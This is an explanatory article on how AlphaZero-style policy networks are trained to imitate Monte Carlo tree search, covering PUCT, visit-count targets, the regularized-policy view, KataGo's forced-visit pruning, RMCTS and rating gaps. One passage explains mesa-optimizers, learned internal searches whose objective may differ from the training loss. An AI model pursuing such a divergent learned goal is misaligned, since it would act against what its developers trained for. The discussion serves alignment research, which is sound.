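# Training policy networks to imitate tree search, and whether this teaches them to look ahead

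## How does a network learn from a tree search?

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. Starting with only the rules, it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and returns, in one pass, a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result. The tree search is a program written by people. It tries out sequences of moves from the current position, runs the network on the positions it reaches, and picks a move after several hundred such runs. During training, AlphaZero uses the search to pick every move of its practice games. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those the search produced.

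The network must therefore reproduce in a single pass a result that the search needed hundreds of passes to produce. It might do this by recognising the kinds of position in which a certain kind of move tends to be good, or by working out some of the coming moves within the pass. Playing strength alone cannot show which method a network uses, and researchers have only recently begun to examine the internals of trained chess networks to find out.

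### Two outputs from one network

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as a function:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$. The number $v$ is the expected result for the player to move, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. The policy network produces $\mathbf{p}$, and the value network, or value head, produces $v$. In AlphaZero the two are parts of one network and share most of their layers.

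A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It goes through a fixed stack of layers, so a hard position gets as much calculation as an easy one. The policy network can play whole games without search by running one forward pass per move and choosing the most probable move. A policy network used this way is called a raw network.

The raw network makes mistakes that a little exploration would catch. In an example from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), the network's first choice may be a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate of that move and switches to a safer one.

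### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to the resulting position. The search grows the tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation follows branches from the root until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, then updates the statistics stored along that path. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions, which evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses the value network instead.

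For every move $a$ from every position $s$ in the tree, the search stores three numbers. The prior $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy network gave the move before any exploration. The visit count $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of those simulations.

A simulation begins with selection. At the root, and again at each position further down, the search takes the move with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

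$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}} \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position as a whole. This is the PUCT rule (the letters stand for "predictor" and "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). The Q-value favours moves that have turned out well. The term $U$ is a bonus for moves that the policy network rated highly and that the search has so far neglected: it shrinks as the move collects visits and creeps up as the other moves collect theirs. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the bonus counts, and in Braun's chess program it is 1.5.

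Selection ends when the route leaves the known tree. The search then adds the new position to the tree (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation) to get priors for all the moves from that position and a value $v$ for the position itself. If the game is already over there, the search uses the game's result instead of running the network. Finally, the search carries the value back up to the root (backup), adding one to the visit count of each move on the route and including the value in that move's average. The value's sign flips at every ply (one move by one player), because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

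To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 simulations, the search has reached the following state.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Q-value | Bonus U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The next simulation goes through B, although the policy network rated A twice as likely. If the averages stayed the same, every simulation would go through B until it had 91 visits, and then A's slowly growing bonus would give A the higher total again. So a prior can influence the search for a while, but a better Q-value outweighs it if the search runs long enough.

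During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. Its predecessor for Go, AlphaGo Zero, ran 1,600.

### From visit counts to a target

When the simulations are over, the search turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, use the formula

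$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

in which $\tau$ is a temperature. With $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are simply each move's share of the simulations, the visit distribution. If the search in the made-up case stopped with B at 91 visits, the shares would be 0.42 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.03 for C. A lower temperature exaggerates the lead of the front-runner. At $\tau = 0.5$ the formula squares the counts, and B's probability rises to 0.63.

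These probabilities are the search-improved target, which the policy network is trained to match. In the example, training moves the network's output from 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 towards 0.42, 0.55, 0.03. The target is called "improved" because Silver and colleagues observed that the search probabilities usually pick out much stronger moves than the network's own. They therefore describe MCTS as a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that turns one way of choosing moves into a better one. The claim is empirical, and the formula does not guarantee improvement in every position. Some later variants compute the target differently. The Gumbel family, for example, builds it from Q-values instead of raw visit counts.

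### The loop

One round of imitation would produce a network that resembles the search it copied. Repetition makes the scheme powerful, because a better policy network gives the search better priors, and a search with better priors produces better training targets. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this loop expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. The algorithm runs as follows.

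1. Start with an initial policy network, which may be random, and build a search that uses it.
2. Generate a set of positions by self-play.
3. Run the search on each position and record its target.
4. Train the network to predict the targets from the positions.
5. Rebuild the search around the new network, and go back to step 2.

Anthony and colleagues say that how fast the network improves depends on two quantities. The first is the gap in strength between the network and the search built on it, because the next network can improve by at most that gap. The second is how much of the gap the network closes when it imitates the search. If either is near zero, improvement stalls. Braun notes that, in practice, searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's initial preference produce many positions but give the network little to learn. His program therefore draws more of its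 training examples from positions where the search changed the network's probabilities a lot.

Anthony and colleagues let the apprentice play the games that supply the training positions, whereas in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the full search plays them. To keep those games varied, AlphaZero added random noise to the priors at the root and chose each move with probability proportional to its visit count. AlphaGo Zero promoted a new network only if it won more than 55% of games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped that test and continually updated a single network. Its chess training used 44 million games and 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each.

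### The loss, term by term

Each position from a finished game becomes a training example with three parts: the position $s$, the search probabilities $\pi$ and the final result $z$, seen from the side of the player who was to move. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, a long series of small changes, each in the direction that reduces a measure of error. This measure is the loss, which Silver and colleagues define for AlphaZero as

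$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the value error, the squared difference between the game's actual result and the value head's forecast. A single result is a noisy measure of how good a position is, since a player can win from a bad one, but over millions of games the value head minimizes this error by predicting the average result from each position.

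The second term is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities and the network's, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$. It is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and it is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that received many simulations. In the made-up case it is 0.94 before training, and the lowest value it could reach with that target is 0.80. The difference of about 0.15 is the KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the network's distribution is from the search's. Gradient descent raises or lowers the network's score for each move according to $\pi_a - p_a$, which is +0.25 for B, −0.18 for A and −0.07 for C. It corrects the scores of all the legal moves, including those that AlphaZero did not play.

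The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant $c$. It keeps the weights from growing large, which guards against overfitting, where the network memorises the training examples and does worse on new ones.

Current systems follow this outline with some changes. Braun's value head predicts separate probabilities for win, draw and loss, and is trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Braun also gives the network two extra outputs during training, one for the length of the remaining game and one for the search probabilities at the next searched position. The second output directly trains the network to predict something about the future, though with a low weight.

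A training example contains the search's probabilities at the root but nothing from the tree beneath it, such as refutations, expected replies, or the hundreds of other positions the search evaluated. Apart from a penalty on the size of the weights, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so any internal calculation that gives the right probabilities will do equally well, whether or not it involves looking ahead.

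### Where the idea came from

The first chess programs combined a search with a way of scoring positions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this pairing from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, showed that the results of a search could be used to improve the scoring. It scored a position, searched some moves ahead, scored the position again using what it had found, and adjusted its scoring formula to shrink the difference. Fifty years later, the chess program Meep applied a related idea to every position in its search tree. After learning from self-play, it beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, according to Silver and colleagues.

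Samuel and the makers of Meep taught their programs to judge positions. Researchers began teaching networks to choose moves later, after MCTS had appeared in 2006 and neural networks had become fast enough to be useful in games. In 2014 Guo and colleagues trained a network to copy the moves that an MCTS player chose in Atari video games. According to Anthony and colleagues, the network played much worse than the search it copied, even after training on 800,000 of the search's moves. Guo's group also did only one round of search and training, so they never used the network to guide a new search.

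AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used a policy network inside its search, but that network had first learned from the games of human experts. In 2017, two groups trained the network on the results of the search it was guiding. Anthony and colleagues at University College London did this for the board game Hex. They trained the network to match the search's distribution of visits across moves, whereas Guo's group had used only the chosen move. DeepMind did it for Go with AlphaGo Zero, a system that "becomes its own teacher" (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi in December 2017, and a year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018, *AlphaZero*) announced the full evaluation in the journal *Science*. DeepMind's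 next program, MuZero, kept the search but replaced the game's rules inside it with a learned model.

### Search outside the network and look-ahead inside it

In all these systems, the search is a separate program from the network. Its tree is stored in memory as a list of positions, which anyone can print out to see which replies the search considered. Reading the code does not reveal whether the network does anything similar within a forward pass.

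In some chess positions, White can force checkmate by giving up a rook. The rook gives check, the king has to capture it, and the queen then mates. A raw network might assign the rook move a high probability because it responds to a pattern, such as an exposed king with a queen and rook nearby, that often went with rook sacrifices in training. Or it might represent the capture and the queen's mating move, and raise the probability of the rook check because of them. This second process is internal look-ahead, which means computing likely future moves inside a single forward pass and using them to choose the present one. Look-ahead can involve just one line of play. Internal search would require the network to also work out a second line, such as one that starts with a queen check, and choose between the two by comparing where they lead. Showing that a network looks ahead is therefore not enough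 to show that it searches.

The distinction interests AI safety researchers because of an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. AlphaZero's programmed search fits that description, and its programmers specified how it scores moves. A mesa-optimizer is a network that learned to do such a search during training, without anyone programming it. Training selects the network for its outputs, so its internal objective could differ from the one in the loss, as long as the two agree on the training examples. In the paper's example, a program learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it may competently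 head for other red objects instead.

By this definition, a network that only follows one likely line of play is not a mesa-optimizer, because it does not search among alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything.

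## What information does a visit distribution carry?

A visit distribution is a compromise between the network's prior and the Q-values that the search found. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed that the visit shares produced by AlphaZero's hand-designed PUCT rule approximately solve a standard optimization problem, which is to find the move probabilities that maximize expected Q-value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty weakens as the number of simulations grows, so the training target mostly repeats the prior after a short search and mostly reflects the Q-values after a long one.

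### The problem that the counts approximately solve

For a single position, let $\pi_\theta$ be the prior, $\mathbf{q}$ the list of Q-values and $\mathbf{y}$ any candidate set of move probabilities. Grill and colleagues define the ideal policy $\bar{\pi}$ as

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{y}} \left[ \mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y} - \lambda_N \, \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta, \mathbf{y}] \right]$$

The term $\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y}$ is the average Q-value for a player who picks moves with probabilities $\mathbf{y}$. On its own it would put everything on the best move. The KL divergence here is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a) \log (\pi_\theta(a)/y_a)$, which is zero when $\mathbf{y}$ equals the prior and grows without limit as $\mathbf{y}$ takes the last of the probability away from any move that had some. The penalty weight is

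$$\lambda_N = c \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}| + N}$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations from the position, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of legal moves and $c$ the constant in the PUCT rule. Once $N$ is well above the number of moves, the weight falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times the simulations halve the penalty.

The link to PUCT takes one substitution. Grill and colleagues credit every move with one extra visit, to avoid dividing by zero, and write the visit share as $\hat{\pi}(a) = (1 + n_a)/(|\mathcal{A}| + N)$. The score that PUCT gives a move then becomes

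$$q_a + \lambda_N \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\hat{\pi}(a)}$$

A visit raises the move's share and so lowers its score. Since the search always visits the move with the highest score, the scores draw together over time. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, point out that $\bar{\pi}$ is essentially the policy at which all the scores are equal. Setting each score to a common value $\alpha$ and solving for the share gives the closed form:

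$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \lambda_N \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - q_a}$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

Grill and colleagues prove that the search visits the move whose extra visit would raise the objective fastest, and that this move's share of visits so far is never above its probability under $\bar{\pi}$. If $\bar{\pi}$ stayed fixed during the search, every move's visit share would be within $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/(|\mathcal{A}|+N)$ of its probability under $\bar{\pi}$. With 30 legal moves, that bound is 0.035 after 800 simulations but 0.36 after 50, which guarantees very little. In a real search, the Q-values change as the tree grows, so $\bar{\pi}$ changes while the visit shares move toward it.

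### A position with three moves

Take a position with moves X, Y and Z, a prior of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q-values of (0, 0, 1). The network likes Z least, and the search has found that Z wins. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the probabilities must satisfy

$$\frac{0.25}{\alpha} + \frac{0.15}{\alpha} + \frac{0.1}{\alpha - 1} = 1$$

This is a quadratic equation with roots near 0.35 and 1.15. Only 1.15 is valid, because setting $\alpha$ to 0.35, which is below Z's Q-value, would make Z's probability negative. The solution is about (0.22, 0.13, 0.65).

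The solution compromises between staying close to the prior and maximizing the expected Q-value, and it scores 0.44 on the objective. Keeping the prior scores 0.20, since the expected Q-value is 0.2 and the penalty is zero. A policy of (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) scores −0.35, since its expected Q-value is 0.98 but its penalty is 1.33.

A weight of 0.5 is large. The table shows the same position with $c = 1.5$ as the search gets longer, assuming the Q-values don't change.

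| Simulations | Penalty weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The probabilities of X and Y shrink slowly as the number of simulations grows. Frankston and Howard note that in a choice between two slot machines, PUCT never stops trying the worse one, whose share of visits shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. This slow decline comes from the order of the two distributions inside the KL divergence. Reversing the order gives probabilities proportional to $\pi_\theta(a) \exp(q_a/\lambda_N)$. In the three-move position, the two formulas agree to two decimal places at a weight of 0.5, but at the weight for 100 simulations the reversed one gives X and Y a combined 0.4% instead of 11%. Frankston and Howard suspect that it lowers the probabilities of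 the weakest moves too much.

X and Y also keep their ratio of five to three in every row. The search found them equally bad, so any preference between them in the target comes from the prior. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on the open-source Go program KataGo, Wu (2019) also notes that PUCT spreads its simulations roughly in proportion to the prior when all the values are equal. Informal tests suggested to him that training depends on this property, and that other selection formulas could disrupt learning even when they made the program play better.

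Expert iteration repeats the process, so the pull toward the prior mostly slows learning rather than blocking it. If the network matched its target exactly and the next search found the same Q-values, a penalty weight of 0.5 would raise Z from 0.20 to 0.65, then 0.87, then 0.96. But a move with a prior of exactly zero would stay at zero, however good it was.

### How far the target pushes each move

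The policy network computes a raw score, or logit, for each move and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_a = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. Putting this into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$L = -\sum_a \pi_a z_a + \log \sum_b e^{z_b}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a} = p_a - \pi_a$$

The gradient on each logit is the prediction minus the target, and gradient descent moves the logit the opposite way. In the three-move position, the pushes are −0.28 for X, −0.17 for Y and +0.45 for Z. They always sum to zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. X is pushed down more than Y, although the two moves are equally bad, because the network had given X more probability.

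*Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (Soemers, Piette and Browne, 2019) used the same loss to train a much simpler apprentice, a weighted sum of small board patterns. The update multiplies the difference between prediction and target by the patterns present for each move. The method also used that difference to choose new patterns to add, favouring combinations that tended to occur when errors were large.

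If the search's visit distribution matches the prior, the policy learns nothing from the position, however many simulations the search ran.

### What stays behind in the tree

The closed form keeps only one number per move from the whole tree below the root, the Q-value. Frankston and Howard illustrate this loss of information with a toy game for one player. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between a reward of −3 and a reward of 2. After about a thousand simulations, starting with no preference between moves, their search finds that the player should go right twice. It values the first step right at about 1.98 and gives it a probability of 98.4%. Simply averaging the −3 and the 2 would have given that step a value of −0.5, and the player would have gone left.

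So the target can depend on working out a later choice correctly. But the formula would give the same 98.4% if going right had ended the game at once with a reward of 1.98. Similarly, a chess move may get 65% of the visits because the search found a forced mate several moves deep, or because the value network gave a high value to the position right after it.

Dividing the visit counts by their total also discards the length of the search. A share of 0.5 might mean 5 simulations out of 10 or 400 out of 800. Someone who knew the prior and the penalty weight could recover the gaps between the Q-values by rearranging the closed form, but AlphaZero's training examples include neither the prior nor the weight.

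Some of the search's information about later positions still reaches the network, because each later position in the game gets its own search and target. This covers only the line actually played. If a tempting move was not played, its refutation is discarded with the search tree.

KataGo ties one step of that line back to the present position. It has a second policy output, which learns to predict the search's probabilities for the opponent's next turn, at 0.15 times the weight of the main policy loss. Wu added it as regularization, meaning a guard against overfitting, and KataGo never uses the output in play. In a test run without it, KataGo reached a rating of 1,255 Elo instead of 1,329 for the same computation. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to scoring about 64% in a match.)

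### When the search is too short

With few simulations, the visit counts can approximate the closed form poorly. If PUCT runs on the three-move position with $c = 1.5$ and each untried move starts with a value of 0, the first five simulations go to X, Y, X, Z and Z. If the search stops after three, the visit distribution is (0.67, 0.33, 0), and training on it would push the probability of the best move, Z, towards zero. The closed form would have returned the prior, because the search had not yet found any difference in value between the moves.

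After five simulations the search has found that Z wins, but the visit counts give (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), while the closed form gives (0.19, 0.11, 0.70) from the same Q-values. By the tenth simulation the counts are close to those values, at (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). Grill and colleagues list these faults of visit counts: they lag behind a discovery, they can express only a few fractions when there are few visits, and they give no improved target for a move that the search never tried.

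They tested the remedy on a scaled-down version of MuZero playing *Ms. Pac-Man*, a game with at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per move, a version that used $\bar{\pi}$ throughout clearly outscored the original, and most of the gain came from using it as the training target. From about 24 simulations, the scores were comparable. With 50, changing the target made no noticeable difference, and any remaining advantage came mostly from using $\bar{\pi}$ to choose moves inside the tree. The theory predicts this pattern, although the counts become reliable with far fewer simulations in a game with 18 actions than in chess.

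Replacing the counts with the closed form does not remove the prior's influence, because the closed form also includes the prior. Braun's chess program shows how much this can matter. With a fixed network, a search of 600 simulations chose the same best move as a search of 10,000 in 72.4% of positions. In the rest, the longer search would have put a different move at the top of the target.

Braun tried to allocate search effort more efficiently. For each position, a controller predicted how far the visit distributions from various numbers of simulations would be from that of a deep search, and assigned simulations accordingly. With about the same total effort, the targets came closer to deep search, but the networks trained on them ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo worse. More than a third of positions had received, on average, about 36% of the normal number of simulations, and almost 9% had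 received an eighth. Their targets stayed close to the prior, yet these positions had full weight in training. Braun suggested that an easy position can agree with deep search while teaching the network little it does not already know. He did not test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with how the network is trained, since a target that matches the network's prediction produces no gradient, even when it is perfectly accurate.

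Wu had met the same problem in Go, where small searches usually stayed close to the prior. KataGo therefore takes its main policy targets only from full searches. At first it played three-quarters of its moves with quick searches of 100 simulations and recorded only the rest, which got a full search of 600. The quick searches let it finish more games, which gave the value network more results to learn from. Removing the scheme lowered KataGo's rating by 87 Elo in Wu's tests. Braun tried a version of it in chess, where games are shorter and results less scarce, but dropped it because the quick searches took 42.9% of the search effort and supplied no main policy targets. He now gives every recorded move a full search.

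### Removing exploration from the target

AlphaZero adds noise to the root priors, which makes the search try some moves that the network gave very little probability. Most of these moves are bad, but their visits still count towards the target, so the network learns to give them probability.

KataGo separates the two jobs. Wu had noticed that even when the noise pointed to a good move, a poor first evaluation could stop the search from coming back to it. KataGo therefore guarantees each root move that has received any visits a minimum number of simulations:

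$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2 \, P(a) \, N}$$

where $P(a)$ is the prior with the noise mixed in and $N$ is the number of simulations so far. For a move with a noisy prior of 0.02, this comes to five visits out of 600. The square root makes the forced share of a bad move fade as the search grows.

KataGo removes the forced visits before recording the target. It computes the PUCT score of the most-visited move, then subtracts up to $n_{\text{forced}}$ visits from each other move, stopping before that move's own score would rise to the same level. It also deletes any move left with a single visit.

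Suppose the favourite has 500 of the 600 visits, a prior of 0.6 and a value of 0.30. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, its score is 0.33. A noise move with five visits and a value of 0 has a score of 0.09. Cutting it to one visit raises its score to 0.27, which is still below the favourite's, so KataGo removes four visits and then the fifth. If the move's value after five visits had been 0.30 instead, its score would be 0.39 and it would keep all five. Pruning therefore removes exploratory visits to bad moves from the training target while keeping visits to moves that turn out to be good.

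Without forced visits and pruning, KataGo reached 1,276 Elo instead of 1,329, and needed about 1.25 times the training to reach the same strength. This comparison removes both techniques at once, so it does not measure the effect of pruning alone. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) added both techniques to Go-Exploit, a variant of AlphaZero that starts practice games from archived positions. Go-Exploit also learned more from the same amount of play with them, though Trudeau and Bowling call their evidence supportive but not definitive. Braun's program also prunes forced visits from its targets.

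Wu saw a more general benefit in pruning, since the visit distribution that suits a search need not be the best training target for a network. Grill and colleagues make a similar criticism of AlphaZero, where any change to the selection rule also changes the training target.

### Training on the closed form

Frankston and Howard take the separation further with RMCTS, a recursive form of the search that does not use visit counts as a target. The closed form at a position depends only on the prior, the Q-values and the number of simulations there, so they compute it at every position in the tree.

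RMCTS first lays out the whole tree from the priors. It uses one of a position's $N$ simulations to evaluate the position with the network and divides the other $N-1$ among the position's moves in proportion to the prior. Then, working back from the leaves, it computes $\bar{\pi}$ at each position from the values below and averages those values with $\bar{\pi}$ as the weights, giving the position's own network value a weight of one simulation. At the root, $\bar{\pi}$ becomes the training target. The visit counts therefore match the prior, apart from rounding, and all the information the search adds is in the Q-values.

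RMCTS is faster than ordinary MCTS. In ordinary MCTS, the results of each simulation help decide where the next one goes, so a search from a single position sends the network one new position at a time. RMCTS decides in advance how to allocate its simulations, so it can evaluate a whole level of the tree together, which suits graphics processors. With 1,024 simulations from one position in Othello, RMCTS took 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 for ordinary MCTS. The advantage is smaller in training, where programs already batch positions from many games. With 64 positions at once and 256 simulations each, RMCTS was 4.7 times as fast.

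RMCTS searches less well per simulation than the ordinary search. With the same network and 256 simulations a move, it lost to the ordinary search by an average of 4 discs over 64 games of Othello. With 512 simulations, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took only 0.18 seconds per game, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary search. Frankston and Howard report that networks trained with RMCTS matched the quality of those trained with the ordinary search in about a third of the time. This is an overall observation from small networks on Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, and they give no learning curves for it.

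RMCTS could work less well in chess, which the paper does not test. It gives a move with a prior of 1% about 5 of 512 simulations even if the first looks winning, whereas PUCT would give that move many more. The paper describes a planned version that repeats the search with updated probabilities, so that later rounds go deeper into the moves that turned out well.

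## How closely does the network match the search it imitates?

A network can learn to play as well as the search it copies if that search stays the same, as Anthony and colleagues showed on a small Hex board in 2017. In AlphaZero-style training, the search runs on the newest network, so it gets stronger whenever the network does. The network without search therefore stays well behind, by more than 1,000 Elo in AlphaGo Zero, KataGo and Braun's chess program.

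### Copying a fixed search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a pair of opposite edges. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board. Their first expert was an older kind of MCTS player that used random playouts instead of a neural network, running 10,000 simulations per move. It searched 100,000 positions, each taken from a different game to avoid near-duplicate examples.

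They then trained one network to predict the move the search chose, and another to match its whole visit distribution. The first mispredicted the search's choice in 47.0% of positions and the second in 47.7%, but the second was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against the first.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two losses treat mistakes. Suppose the search gives moves A, B and C 50%, 45% and 5% of its visits. One network predicts 45%, 50% and 5%, and another predicts 45%, 5% and 50%. Both rank the wrong move first, but the first network's top move is nearly as good as A, while the second's is one that the search rarely visited. A loss based only on the search's chosen move, A, is 0.80 for both networks because both gave A 45%. A loss based on the full visit distribution is 0.86 for the first network and 1.78 for the second, so training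 corrects the more serious mistake much more strongly.

Anthony and colleagues next let the current network play the games and had the search label another 300,000 of the resulting positions, in three batches. The training examples now resembled the positions that the network would reach on its own. This added 120 Elo, and the final network won 87 of 162 games (54%, plus or minus about 8 points) against the search it had copied. With one forward pass, the network now played about as well as the search did with 10,000 simulations.

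A network can play as well as a search even though it often fails to predict the search's moves. In many of these cases, the move it predicts is probably about as good as the one the search chose. Random playouts also make any single search noisy, and a network trained on 400,000 searches may average out some of their individual errors. Anthony and colleagues did not test this second explanation.

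### Why the improved network makes a stronger search

After the network had matched the search, Anthony and colleagues used its probabilities as a bonus in the search's selection formula, much as PUCT does. With 10,000 simulations each, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo. Running the network halved the speed of the search, but this mattered little by comparison. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against one with the original number.

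Imitation had made the raw network about as strong as the plain search, so the search guided by that network must also have been far stronger than the network alone.

The network helps so much because it saves simulations. An empty 9 × 9 board offers 81 moves, so 10,000 simulations spread evenly would give each move about 120, and many would be wasted on hopeless moves. The bonus steers the search away from most hopeless moves at every position in the tree, leaving more simulations for the plausible moves and the replies to them.

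Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a method that trains a network without any search. REINFORCE plays complete games, then makes the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. They ran each method five times, starting from the best imitation network, and measured computation in network evaluations. Expert iteration produced stronger raw networks sooner, and it improved at every iteration with little variation between runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the network from learning plans that work only against its current opponent.

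Smaller rounds worked better because improvements reached the search sooner. Searching 24,300 new positions at a time and training on the latest 243,000 clearly beat three rounds of 243,000 new positions each. In a longer run, Anthony and colleagues added a value network after about 550,000 positions and then searched about 7.4 million more. The later raw networks were clearly stronger than guided searches from earlier in the run.

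The final program, using search, played against MoHex 1.0, then the latest publicly available version of the program that had dominated computer Hex. MoHex uses a hand-written theorem prover to discard provably inferior moves. When each program had 10,000 simulations, the new program won 75.3% of games. It still won 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000 simulations, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds a move, more than six times as long as the new program took. Anthony and colleagues could not obtain MoHex 2.0 for a match, which was about 250 Elo stronger than 1.0 on a larger board.

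### What the rating gap measures

The AlphaGo Zero paper rated the program at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move. Without search, the raw network reached 3,055, slightly less than the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the searching program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post about AlphaZero, puts 5,185 at over 1,500 points above the best human players, so the raw network was roughly 600 points below them.

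Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 Elo means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. Ratings this far apart are based on results against programs of intermediate strength, and nobody checks the figure by direct play.

The gap measures how much the search adds to the network in real games, not how accurately the network predicts its targets. Small errors build up over a game. A player who makes a losing mistake on 2% of moves has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 moves without one. In an earlier series of chess experiments, Braun found that playing strength kept rising after the network's accuracy on a fixed set of positions had mostly levelled off. AlphaGo Zero's search also used the value network throughout the tree, while the raw network chose moves from its policy alone. And five seconds allowed a longer search than the 1,600 simulations behind each training target.

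*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of a KataGo network with different amounts of search. Without search, the network rates about 2,738 on the scale of goratings.org, a site that ranks professional Go players. This is the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move add about 325 Elo, enough for a place in the world's top 500. With 512 simulations, the gain is about 1,762 Elo, which raises the rating to 4,500, over 600 points above the top human. These combined ratings are only approximate because the gains come from games between KataGo networks, while the scale is based on human players.

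Braun's 2026 chess program shows a similar pattern. The ratings below come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, with a fixed amount of search. Each has an uncertainty of about 50 points.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
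| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations add about as much Elo as the next 99,900. Braun's training searches grew from 300 to 800 simulations as the network improved. Interpolating from the table gives an 800-simulation search a rating of around 2,880 Elo, about 1,200 above the raw network. This is a closer comparison than AlphaGo Zero's because it compares the network with a search of the same size as those that produced its later training targets.

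### How strong raw chess networks have become

Braun's network has only 6.3 million parameters. The strongest raw networks trained on search outputs come from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer-run, open-source project that uses AlphaZero's method. In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), its team tested several of them on 1,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, with difficulty ratings from 2,200 to 2,800. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution.

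The team tested the networks in two ways. In the policy test, a network played its most probable move. In the value test, it evaluated the position after every legal move and picked the best, which amounts to a search one ply deep. Choosing by value was typically about 150 Elo stronger but required one forward pass for each legal move.

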